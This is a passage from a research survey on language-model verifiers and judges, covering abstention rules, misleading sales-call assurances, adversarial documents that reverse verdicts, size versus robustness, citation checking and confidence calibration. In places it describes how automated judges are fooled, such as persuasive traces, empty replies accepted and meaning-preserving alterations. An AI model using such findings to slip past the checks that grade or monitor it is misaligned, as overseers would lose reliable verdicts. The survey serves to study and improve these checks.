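One of the 18 is the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring the contributions of workers. The verifier read a sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions, and concluded in its reasoning that the claim was refuted, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule replaced that verdict with "not enough information" because the verifier had not marked any passage as supporting the claim. The final answer was wrong, but more searching would not have helped. In another case, the verifier itself abstained.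 It did not conclude that a film isn't horror from a passage describing it as science fiction, which is defensible because a film can be both.

A rule that makes a system abstain whenever the verifier can't cite a supporting passage also complicates the removal test. The system may look well grounded even if its model answers from memory, so a fair test of the model has to use the verdict it gave before the rule was applied.

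The system's record on undecided claims matches the DeBERTa results. For 39 of the 65 Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information", the small collections contained nothing on the subject, and the system got 38 right. For the other 26, the collections contained evidence for a closely related claim, and the system got only 11 right. When Pavlíček and colleagues let it search all of Wikipedia, where text on the subject is easy to find, it got 14 of the 65 right and gave a definite verdict on 48. They did not check whether the retrieved pages justified those verdicts, so some of the verdicts may be correct and the labels wrong.

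### Sources that mislead

In all these tests, a verifier does well if it relies only on the text, but that policy fails when the text comes from someone with a reason to mislead. *Persuaded, Not Informed* (Balakavi, 2026) studies sales calls. A model reads a transcript and decides whether the deal is sound or which of four conditions it fails: budget, authority to buy, need or timeline. In an illustrative call, a customer wants nine units within a day for about 4,000 dollars, and the sales representative promises that the order fits the budget and that installation takes a day. According to the company's records, nine units cost 5,399.91 dollars, at 599.99 dollars each, and take three days to install.

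Across 100 calls, the representative's assurance contradicted the records in 31 cases. Seven models that read only the transcript each accepted the assurance in at least 87% of these cases. Newer models were misled too, Claude Fable 5.1 in 29 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 28.

These figures don't show that the assurances caused the errors. Without the price list, no model could have known that the order was too expensive. It could at best have said that it couldn't tell, but the task apparently didn't allow that answer. A comparison with calls in which the representative gave no assurance would help, but only three failures came from such calls. Balakavi acknowledges that the design can't establish the cause.

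Two older models did worse overall when Balakavi gave them the records and asked for a verdict. GPT-4o's share of fully correct answers fell from 53% to 20% because it began to find budget and timeline problems in sound deals. Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, had been misled in 30 of the 31 cases, but it got 76% of all 100 calls fully right when it had the catalogue and judged each condition separately. The figure was 80% when code did the calculations from facts that Claude had extracted. A lack of information therefore probably caused much of the original failure, despite the paper's title. Balakavi works for a company that sells software based on the approach that uses code.

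Verifiers also tend to follow documents that contradict what they may have memorised. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence* (Amirshahi, 2026), five models checked COVID-19 claims and news rumours, and frequently reversed their verdicts when the supplied document took the opposite side. In a related test with health questions, documents written to mislead could reduce six models' agreement with the truth to almost zero. Including a single helpful document among them raised agreement substantially. Together with the removal tests, these results suggest that models are more likely to use memorised information to fill gaps in a text than to override what it states.

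### Truth and support

Whether such a reversal is an error depends on what the user asked. A verifier checking whether a report supports a sentence in its summary should follow the report, even where the report is wrong. But when the user asks whether a rumour is true, the verifier should also use what it learned in training, because that is evidence too.

Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, argue for checking claims with the knowledge stored in a model's parameters. Searching for evidence can add several seconds per claim, the search may return irrelevant passages, and the collection being searched may not cover the subject. A model trained on much of the public record shouldn't need a search to confirm that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. In their task, the verifier is given only the claim and returns the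 probability that it is true.

The researchers compared 18 methods on nine datasets. Methods that read a model's internal activations often did better than those that used the probabilities of its words. The researchers' own method, which trains a simple classifier on each of the model's middle layers and combines the scores, did best on average.

How much a model remembers varies greatly with the subject and the model. Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, asked ten recent models 98 questions about Mexican financial regulation. With passages that contained the answer, the models got 97 to 100% right. Without the passages, and allowed to abstain, they got 16 to 36% right. On 56 other questions for which a search had found nothing, accuracy ranged from 34% for gpt-oss-120b to 89% for Claude Fable 5. The models were answering questions rather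 than judging claims, and other models graded the answers, but a verifier working from memory would draw on the same knowledge.

The models also failed to separate what they remembered from what the retrieved passages said. On 35 questions where the passages held only part of the answer or none of it, 38% of responses credited the passages with an answer they didn't contain, and the models abstained in only 9%. The prompt discouraged abstaining by telling the models always to answer, and no human has checked how the responses were classified.

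A verifier could avoid this confusion by giving two verdicts, one on whether the text supports the claim and one on whether the claim is true. For the Queen example with its key sentence deleted, the verdicts would be "not enough information" and "probably true, from memory". The first verdict needs a rule like the one in *LLMpedia* that missing evidence never refutes a claim, because a judge without it marks claims false when the evidence doesn't address them. The removal test could then check both verdicts, since deleting the evidence should change the first and leave the second largely unchanged.

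## Whether larger verifiers are more robust

One view is that larger verifiers do better on some checks, no better on others and sometimes worse. For instance, some large judges accepted empty replies more often than smaller ones did, and Gupta and Joshi describe larger judges as "not reliably safer". Many developers instead assume that robustness grows with capability, and use the strongest model they can afford as the verifier, because larger models usually remember more and solve harder problems.

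Capability isn't the same as size, since it also depends on training. Most published comparisons change both at once.

### Hard problems and strong writers

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. Each model answered each of 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning 64 times. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of all the models, and a model's ability by its own success rate. Every model then checked up to eight answers per problem from each model, half of them correct where possible, and explained its reasoning before each verdict.

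As problems got harder, the verifiers rejected more right answers, but their success at catching wrong answers showed no clear trend. Zhou and colleagues say the rejections increased because verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so a verifier that gets the problem wrong rejects a right answer. On the hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections contained a mistake in its own solution.

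This habit can push balanced accuracy below 50%, as happened on hard verbal-reasoning problems. Suppose a question has $k$ options, and the verifier always picks a wrong one and passes only answers that match it. It then rejects every right answer. If the writer's wrong answers are spread evenly over the $k-1$ wrong options, the verifier rejects a share $(k-2)/(k-1)$ of them, so

$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{k-2}{k-1}.$$

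This is 25% with three options and 44% with ten. The verbal-reasoning set included three-option questions. The effect did not appear in the knowledge questions, which had up to ten options, or in the mathematics questions, which had open-ended answers.

The strength of the model that wrote the answer mainly affected how often verifiers caught errors. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. All the models that wrote answers had the same problems, so the stronger model's errors were not simply errors on harder problems.

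Weak writers often contradict themselves, make basic arithmetic mistakes or never state a final answer. A strong writer is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, which leaves no surface error for a verifier to notice. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini look for surface errors in 98,782 wrong answers, and it found fewer in answers from stronger writers.

Shared mistakes may also contribute, since Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. But nearly every verifier that Zhou and colleagues tested did worse on solutions from strong writers, so similarity between models can't be the whole explanation. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) similarly reports that, on GSM8K, three language-model raters were worse at recognising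 wrong answers from frontier models than from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The persuasive DeepSeek traces that misled even strong judges fit this pattern too.

### The verifier's own ability

Averaged over all problems, a model's balanced accuracy as a verifier rose almost linearly with its ability to solve them. The relationship held best on problems of medium difficulty. On mathematics problems solved in 40 to 50% of attempts, Qwen3-32B succeeded about 80% of the time and had a balanced accuracy of about 75%, while a model that succeeded about half the time had a balanced accuracy of about 70%.

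On harder problems, which only 20 to 30% of attempts solved, being better at solving them made models almost no better at verifying solutions. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of around 70%. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything but still differed by about 10 points as verifiers. Evidently, a model can be able to solve a problem and still miss a subtle error in someone else's solution.

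Two Qwen3 models that reasoned at length, with thinking on, caught more errors as problems got easier, which the other verifiers did not do consistently. But the two Qwen3 models still missed more of the errors made by strong writers.

### When a 7B verifier matches GPT-4o

Zhou and colleagues also used verifiers as filters. A model wrote 64 answers to each problem, and the verifier discarded those it judged wrong. Filtering with Qwen2.5-7B raised the share of correct answers nearly as much as filtering with GPT-4o on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and on answers written by strong models. But neither verifier raised the share by more than about 10 points in those cases, so Qwen2.5-7B did well only relative to GPT-4o.

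An example shows why strong writers leave so little to gain. Suppose half of the answers are right and a verifier passes 95% of those. If it also passes 32% of the wrong ones, as Qwen2.5-72B did with Llama's errors, the accepted answers are

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.32} = 75\%$$

right, a gain of 25 points. If it passes 83% of the wrong ones, as it did with Qwen3-32B's errors, the figure is 53% and the gain is 3 points. On very easy problems the limit is simpler, because there are few wrong answers to discard.

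A strong verifier is most useful when the model writing the answers is weaker. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points.

### Newer models on proofs

A test of newer verifiers also found a modest gap between larger and smaller models. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four open models on human-graded proofs of Olympiad-level problems. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were also less consistent, giving the same verdict in all three runs on up to 25% fewer proofs.

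The smaller models' main weakness was leniency. On average, they accepted flawed proofs 13.3 points more often than the frontier models, while the two groups differed by only 1.1 points in how often they rejected sound proofs. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B repeated an invalid combination of inequalities and approved it. In another, it supplied a missing justification itself and passed the proof as if the writer had given it.

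Prompts could matter more than size. One strict step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points because it made the model reject many sound proofs. Naik and colleagues then searched for a set of prompts that compensate for each other's weaknesses. Under one of them, the model tries to repair the proof and rejects it if the repair is more than trivial, which uses the model's habit of filling gaps to detect them. The final version makes 12 calls with eight different prompts and accepts a proof if at least eight calls accept it. On one of the three datasets, it raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, above that of the frontier models. The frontier models made only one call per verdict, though, compared with the small model's 12.

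### Citations checked from memory

Checking citations without a search tool depends much more on memory. *HALLMARK* gives a verifier a bibliography entry and asks whether it is a real reference. The fakes include invented papers, real papers with another paper's authors, and titles that differ from the original by a word or two. The main comparison uses 1,119 entries, 513 of them real. In per cent, with balanced accuracy worked out from the two error rates:

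| Verifier | Fake entries accepted (FAR) | Real entries rejected (FRR) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.5 | 94.0 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.3 | 94.9 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0 | 97.9 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.5 | 94.7 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.0 | 53.3 | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.9 | 70.2 | 60.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.4 | 44.4 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.4 | 5.0 | 71.3 |
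| GPT-5.4 | 23.3 | 22.8 | 77.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.4 | 15.4 | 87.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.4 | 16.1 | 87.8 |

The four smallest models called nearly every entry fake, and an eightfold increase in size made no difference. Their low false-acceptance rates are therefore of no practical use. If 20 of 1,000 submitted citations were fake, Qwen3-4B would flag about 941, so a human would have to check nearly all of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would flag about 176, including 18 of the 20 fakes.

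The small models also stated high confidence, with a median of 0.95 at every size. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the same median whether their verdicts were right or wrong, and their average confidence was only 0.008 and 0.001 higher, respectively, on right verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were much better calibrated, with expected calibration errors of 0.041 and 0.052, compared with 0.297 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

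All four Qwen3 models scored near chance, so 32 billion parameters were not enough for this task with this prompt. These scores therefore show little about how size affects a verifier that already knows some of the papers. Among larger models, size is a poor guide to performance. DeepSeek-V3.2 has nearly three times as many parameters as Qwen3-235B but rejected more real citations.

The date of the training data also matters. On papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1 rejected 75.9% of the real citations, up from 41.1% on older papers, while the rates for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 barely changed. Those two had the most recent training data of the models in the main comparison, so that data may have included the papers.

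### Damaged reasoning in solving

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested 13 models on a task related to verification. They damaged the first few steps of solutions to GSM8K problems in one of five ways and had the models finish the solutions. In one example, the damaged step gave 42 + 14 as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o-mini continued from 54 and got the wrong answer. On another problem, Gemini 3 Flash called a false number a typo, corrected it and got the right answer.

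They measured robustness as accuracy with damaged steps divided by accuracy with intact ones. For arithmetic errors, their fitted line rises by 0.194 for every tenfold increase in parameters. For skipped steps it rises by only 0.031. Three models from Mistral show the same contrast within one company's range. The figures are accuracy in per cent, with intact steps and then with damaged ones:

| Model | Parameters | Arithmetic error | Skipped steps |
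|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 3B | 80 → 22 | 78 → 63 |
| Ministral 8B | 8B | 98 → 69 | 96 → 86 |
| Mistral Large | 675B | 97 → 89 | 97 → 97 |

Skipped steps lowered the 13 models' scores by only 2 points on average, compared with 18 for arithmetic errors, so larger models had little room to do better. The slopes are also rough, because Aravindan and Kejriwal had to guess the sizes of the five closed models. For example, they put GPT-5.2 at 2 trillion parameters.

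Arithmetic errors and skipped steps probably affect a verifier differently. A model that detects the error in 42 + 14 = 54 can reject the step. But a model that easily fills in a missing step may be a more lenient verifier, as GPT-OSS-120B was when it supplied the missing justification in a proof. The skipped-step results therefore can't show that larger verifiers are better at finding gaps.

### Separating size from training

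Comparing models from different generations shows which one to choose, but it can't isolate the effect of size. Claude Haiku 4.5 did far worse on citations than Opus 4.7, but Anthropic doesn't publish the size of either model. Qwen3-32B has less than half the parameters of Qwen2.5-72B, yet it solved more problems, presumably because it was trained better.

The Qwen3 models from 4B to 32B in *HALLMARK* come much closer to isolating the effect of size, because they share a family, a generation, a prompt and a hosting service. Lu and colleagues made similar comparisons within families on nine tasks, with verifiers from 0.5B to 72B. Larger verifiers were more accurate and rejected fewer right answers, but the rate at which they accepted wrong answers changed erratically with size and often rose, especially when the answers came from models in the verifier's own family. Lu and colleagues discarded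 replies without a readable verdict, which may make the smallest models look better than they are if they gave more such replies.

This seems to conflict with the proof results, where smaller models accepted more flawed work. But the frontier models in that test differed from the open ones in training as well as size, and finding a gap in a long proof is a different task from checking a short answer.

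Some studies compare models of the same size with different training. Lu and colleagues compared untuned Qwen models with same-size versions that had been trained further, including to reason. The trained versions solved more problems and were more useful for checking answers from other model families, but they also accepted more of their own wrong answers. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compares Qwen3.5-9B with Tmax-9B, a version trained further on command-line tasks. The training raised the success rate on one benchmark from 42.0% to 55.1%, but it hardly improved checking. When each model had to pick a successful attempt from the same 32, Qwen3.5-9B did so 54.2% of the time and Tmax-9B 55.4%. The much larger GLM-5.2 reached 64.6%. On one task where only one of the 32 attempts had worked, Qwen3.5-9B marked 31 as successes.

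Training aimed at judging can make judges more robust, and larger judges may gain more from it. *VERA* (2026) tested judges on adversarial items from LLMBar, where the judge picks which of two responses follows the instructions better. With the best of the standard training methods it tried, the 14B judge scored 57.1%, no better than the 8B judge's 59.6%. With *VERA*'s own method, the 14B judge scored 70.2% and the 8B judge 65.0%.

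The way a model searches for errors can also matter more than its size. Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, asked Qwen3 models which steps of a damaged logical argument were true. When prompted to explain first, the 4B model labelled 59% of the steps correctly and the 8B model only 38%. In mathematics, the 4B model scored 61% and the 8B model 70%. Kim and colleagues then tried different combinations of true and false labels and kept those that made the known final answer most probable. On the logic problems, this raised accuracy to 91% for the 4B model and 95% for the 8B model. The prompted models had also been given the final answer, so the improvement came from the search. Fine-tuning on the search results let the 8B model label about 96% of the steps correctly without the answer, although Kim and colleagues had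 inserted the errors artificially.

### What a small verifier can safely do

Small verifiers are safest to use for checking claims against a supplied document after being trained to do so, as Rao and colleagues' 1B model and the MiniCheck models were. Very small models are limited even with reasoning, as the 0.6B Qwen3 judge was on harder comparisons.

Zhou and colleagues' results also support using small verifiers on easy problems, where they seldom reject right answers, but only to choose which answers to recheck. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are right, and the verifier rejects 5% of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. It rejects 95 answers, 50 of which are wrong. Rechecking those 95 removes half of the errors for less than a tenth of the work of rechecking all 1,000. The verifier accepts the other 50 wrong answers, so acceptance alone is not a reason to trust an answer.

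*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that weaker judges were more sensitive to the wording of the prompt. It also found that checking several criteria in one call lowered accuracy, particularly in coding tasks, so it is safer to ask about one criterion per call.

A small verifier shouldn't judge citations from memory, and its approval is weak evidence that an answer is right when a much stronger model wrote it. For other tasks, Zhou and colleagues suggest an inexpensive test in which a developer runs a small and a large verifier on right and wrong answers from the model being checked, then compares the verifiers' balanced accuracy. If the scores are close, the smaller verifier is the better value, provided it improves on having no verifier.

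## What happens to the verifier's confidence

Developers could use an imperfect verifier more widely if its confidence dropped whenever its verdicts became less reliable, because a system could then pass low-confidence verdicts to a larger model or a person. If confidence stays high while accuracy falls, neither the user nor the system is warned.

To measure confidence, an experimenter can ask the verifier to state a number, look up the probability of its verdict, or repeat the check and count how often the verdicts agree. Asking for a number takes almost no extra computation. Token probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models, and each repeated check requires another run of the verifier.

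### Three sources of confidence compared

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compared these sources in judges that reason before their verdicts. The values are AUROC scores for how well each source separates right verdicts from wrong ones on JudgeBench, where a judge has to pick the correct answer from a pair. A score of 0.5 means no separation. The J1 models have extra training as judges, and the last column measures how much repeated outputs differ in meaning.

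| Judge | Token probabilities | Stated number | Disagreement among outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Llama 70B | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Token probabilities did worst, probably in part because written reasoning concentrates probability on one verdict. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports the same problem in judges that verify answers through a series of smaller checks. When the judge had to reply in a structured format, the probability of its verdict was above 0.999. In three Qwen3.5 judges, this probability tended to be higher on wrong verdicts than on right ones, with an AUROC of 0.32 to 0.49. Reversing the ranking would turn an AUROC of 0.32 into 0.68, but a set of graded verdicts is needed to know that it should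 be reversed.

Qi and colleagues instead computed confidence from the judge's written reasoning, based on whether the steps agree with the verdict, how clearly the separate checks favor one answer, and how well the evidence supports the reasoning. This raised the AUROC to 0.56–0.70 for the Qwen judges, and it reached 0.72–0.91 for GPT-4.1-mini. The method can't be used on a direct verdict, which has no reasoning to measure.

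When a model answers without reasoning first, its token probabilities can be more informative than the confidence it states. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) took token probabilities from five small models' one-token answers to the hard ten-option questions of MMLU-Pro. Llama-3.2-3B got 23% right, and its calibration error was 0.085 using token probabilities and 0.625 using stated confidence. In all five models, stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. On easier tasks, neither measure was consistently better. The models were answering questions rather than checking answers, so the result may not apply to verifiers that give a verdict without reasoning.

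A model can also fail to state its confidence. With one prompt wording, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence in fewer than 5% of its replies on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

### Stated confidence that hardly changes with size

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which answered multiple-choice questions from two datasets and stated their confidence. Their median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both datasets. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy rose towards this nearly constant confidence, not because they were more cautious.

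If a model always states the same confidence $c$, all its answers fall into one bin, and

$$\text{ECE} = |\,c - \text{accuracy}\,|.$$

Take two Gemma 3 models on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. The 4B model got 72.6% right and the 12B model 89.2%. If both always stated 0.95, their calibration errors would be

$$0.95 - 0.726 = 0.224 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.95 - 0.892 = 0.058.$$

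Shen measured a calibration error of 0.224 for the smaller model and 0.068 for the larger one. The larger model looks about three times better calibrated, but its confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.509 compared with 0.544 for the smaller model. The larger model got about 137 of the 1,271 questions wrong, and its stated confidence gave almost no indication of which ones.

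The same 12B model got only 67.1% right on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and its calibration error rose to 0.262. Its good calibration on ARC had depended on the questions being easy.

Shen studied question answering, but the small Qwen3 verifiers in *HALLMARK* also had the same median confidence, 0.95, at every size.

Stated confidence may be more useful from newer proprietary judges, as it was from two Claude models in *HALLMARK*. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies judges that assess whether a text is faithful to its source, calls the earlier evidence mixed. Stated confidence was informative in some question-answering tests, but in others it was too high or bunched on a few round numbers.

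### Confidence when reasoning is removed

Direct measurements of a verifier's calibration with and without its written reasoning are hard to find. The closest comparison is for question answering rather than verification. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised the model's calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.046 to 0.087 and lowered it on TruthfulQA from 0.386 to 0.346. It also lowered the AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.794 to 0.569, so confidence became much worse at separating correct answers from errors, even though it matched accuracy better on average.

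Such a test for verifiers would need to specify whether the model gives its confidence before or after reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence before reasoning estimates the chance of solving the problem, while confidence afterwards estimates whether the answer reached is correct. For a verifier, the first should match its success rate over repeated checks of the same item, and the second should match whether that particular verdict is correct. Comparing both with the same target could make one look badly calibrated only because it estimates something else.

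Radharapu and colleagues found that judges gave better-calibrated confidence when the prompt told them to reason about their uncertainty and use hedging phrases.

### Training on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a standard way to train reasoning models, can also make them overconfident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with its thinking mode off, and its average confidence on AIME problems rose from 0.88 to above 0.98. The reward depends only on correctness, so training favours concentrating probability on a rewarded solution and gives the model no benefit for expressing doubt.

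Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the effect depends on the source of confidence:

| Source | Stage | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Before training | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities | After training | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated number | Before training | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated number | After training | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

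Overconfidence rose when measured by token probability but fell when measured by stated confidence. Ma and colleagues define overconfidence as the part of the ECE that comes from bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. By that definition it can't exceed the ECE, so the reported overconfidence of 0.362, alongside an ECE of 0.248, must come from some other calculation, perhaps an average over the overconfident answers alone. AUROC fell for both measures of confidence, which means confidence became a worse guide to which answers were wrong, even though the ECE improved as accuracy rose.

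Ma and colleagues corrected much of this miscalibration by rewarding the stated confidence separately from the answer. The confidence target combined whether that answer was correct with the share of the model's eight attempts at the problem that were correct. Calibration error fell to 0.128, and accuracy was 60.8%. When they trained both goals through a single signal, calibration error was 0.258 and accuracy was 57.3%.

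These experiments trained models to solve problems, and training a verifier may have a different effect. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), reinforcement learning widened the gap between a verifier's ratings of right and wrong AIME solutions and made the ratings less variable. That makes errors easier to find, but it doesn't show that the ratings match actual success rates. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) also cites earlier work in which models trained to reason were better calibrated.

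### Why ordinary inputs give no assurance about altered ones

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, altered questions in ways meant to preserve their meaning while lowering the model's stated confidence. They mainly tested two older models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5. One kind of alteration lowered confidence by 5.8 points on average and changed 22% of the originally correct answers. Another lowered it by 7.6 points and changed 42%. These drops in confidence were far too small to reflect the lost answers. Most of the defences they tried had no effect or made matters worse.

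Suppose a verifier is right on 90% of ordinary items, with an average confidence of 0.90. If an alteration had the second of these effects and corrected none of its errors, accuracy would be

$$0.90 \times (1 - 0.42) = 52\%,$$

while confidence would still be about 0.82. The verifier was perfectly calibrated on average before the alteration and is overconfident by 30 points after it.

A calibration result holds only for the kind of items on which it was measured. An alteration can make verdicts less accurate without changing the confidence, and a correction fitted to the original items will then be wrong. Shen also proves that recalibration leaves the AUROC unchanged if it keeps the order of the confidence scores. For Gemma3-1B on ARC, one such correction cut the calibration error from 0.687 to 0.030, but the AUROC stayed at 0.516. The corrected scores reflected the model's overall accuracy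 fairly well but were of little use for choosing which answers to recheck.

Confidence thresholds can also fail when they are applied to a new task. Shen chose thresholds on ARC that should have kept the error rate among accepted answers to 20%, then applied them to TruthfulQA. Llama3.1-8B still answered 96% of the questions, and about half of those answers were wrong.

Training for better calibration can reduce a model's calibration error on unfamiliar data but still leave it higher than on familiar data. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* averaged the stated confidence of a reasoning model's attempts that agreed on an answer. The paper's training lowered the calibration error from 17.6% to 9.7% on familiar data and from 30.5% to 18.2% on unfamiliar data. The trained model was therefore still slightly worse on unfamiliar data than the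 original had been on familiar data.

### Probes on a judge's internal activations

Radharapu and colleagues also tried to estimate a judge's uncertainty from its internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. They took the activations at the last token of the judge's output, usually from a middle layer, and trained a simple linear model called a probe to predict whether the verdict was correct. Training minimised the Brier score and left the judge unchanged. Once trained, the probe needs only one run of the judge, whereas repeated voting needs ten.

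The training data came from pairs of answers that differed in correctness or in human preference. These are the calibration errors on two benchmarks that the probes had not seen:

| Judge | JudgeBench: stated | JudgeBench: votes | JudgeBench: probe | RewardBench: stated | RewardBench: votes | RewardBench: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.188 | 0.171 | 0.119 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.145 |
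| Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.155 | 0.182 | 0.074 | 0.078 | 0.031 | 0.140 |

The probes did best on JudgeBench and worst on RewardBench, where the judges are usually right. On an easy benchmark, a judge that is almost always confident looks well calibrated, as the Gemma model did on ARC, while a probe that gives lower confidence looks underconfident.

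The improvement on JudgeBench is mostly in the level of confidence. The probes' AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.71, which was at most 0.06 above that of stated confidence and, for GPT-OSS, below it. A probe can therefore better estimate how often a judge is wrong while hardly improving the choice of verdicts to recheck. It also needs access to the model's activations and a set of graded verdicts, and it may need retraining if the judge is retrained.

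### The pattern of votes

A majority vote treats a 5–4 split the same as a unanimous 9–0. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, used the whole pattern of votes, including ties, from judges that compare two answers. If the only options are "correct" and "incorrect", their formula reduces to

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{(a+1)^{\beta}}{(a+1)^{\beta} + (b+1)^{\beta}},$$

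where $a$ and $b$ are the votes for each option and $\beta$ comes from graded examples. With $\beta = 1$, nine votes to none gives $10/11 = 0.91$, and five to four gives $6/11 = 0.55$. If a judge is often unanimously wrong, the fitted $\beta$ will be smaller and the probabilities closer to 0.5.

With 12 votes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method raised accuracy on factuality comparisons from 42.4% with majority voting to 56.6%, and on mathematics from 63.5% to 72.3%. Roughly 50 graded examples per task were enough. Much of the gain on factuality probably came from learning when to call a tie. Ties made up 53% of those pairs, but majority voting declared a tie in only about 6%. A verifier with two possible verdicts would not get that gain, because the formula would leave its majority verdict unchanged and only supply a confidence.

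Dadkhahi and colleagues report accuracy and the size of errors but not calibration, so it is unknown how well such a confidence would match actual success rates. The fitted values also transferred poorly between translation and the other tasks. If an input misleads the verifier every time, the wrong verdict is unanimous and gets the highest confidence.

### Lower confidence after a distraction

Jawad and Caragea (2026), in *CaliDist*, test whether an answer survives pressure. The method adds a misleading statement to the prompt for each label that the model didn't choose, such as a claim that Wikipedia gives a different answer. It then lowers the original confidence according to how the model reacts. If $\mu$ is the average confidence of the changed answers, counting unchanged ones as zero, and $\delta$ is the shift in average confidence, the raw reliability score is

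$$\lambda = \frac{1-\mu}{\delta}.$$

Suppose a verifier answers "supported" with confidence 0.95. One distraction makes it answer "refuted" with confidence 0.80, and another leaves it at "supported" with confidence 0.90. Then $\mu = 0.80/2 = 0.40$, $\delta = 0.95 - 0.85 = 0.10$ and $\lambda = 6$. If the verifier had still answered "supported" under both distractions, with confidence 0.94 each time, $\lambda$ would be 100. A curve fitted to 200 graded examples converts $\lambda$ into a factor between 0 and 1, which multiplies the original confidence.

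Average calibration error across seven language tasks fell from 23% to 7%. In one of them, ContractNLI, a model decides whether a contract supports a statement, which is close to claim-checking. The error in Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence on that task fell from 29.8% to 4.6%.

Much of the improvement may come from lowering confidence everywhere. Qwen3-8B began with a calibration error and a Brier score of 0.386 on scientific claims, which is what a model would get if it were wrong 38.6% of the time and always fully confident. Replacing every confidence with the accuracy, 0.614, would lower the Brier score to

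$$0.614 \times 0.386 = 0.237.$$

*CaliDist* reached 0.228 with the Wikipedia-style distractions, so the reactions themselves added only about 0.01. But they helped identify errors, raising the AUROC from 0.638 to 0.683.

The method helped GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash only slightly when it used their stated confidence, possibly because it divides by $\delta$. If a model changes its answer but states the same confidence, $\delta$ is almost zero and $\lambda$ becomes very large, so an unstable answer can score as more reliable than a stable one whose confidence shifted slightly. This would happen often with a model that nearly always gives its confidence as 0.95.

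### Why a small graded set often yields no guarantee

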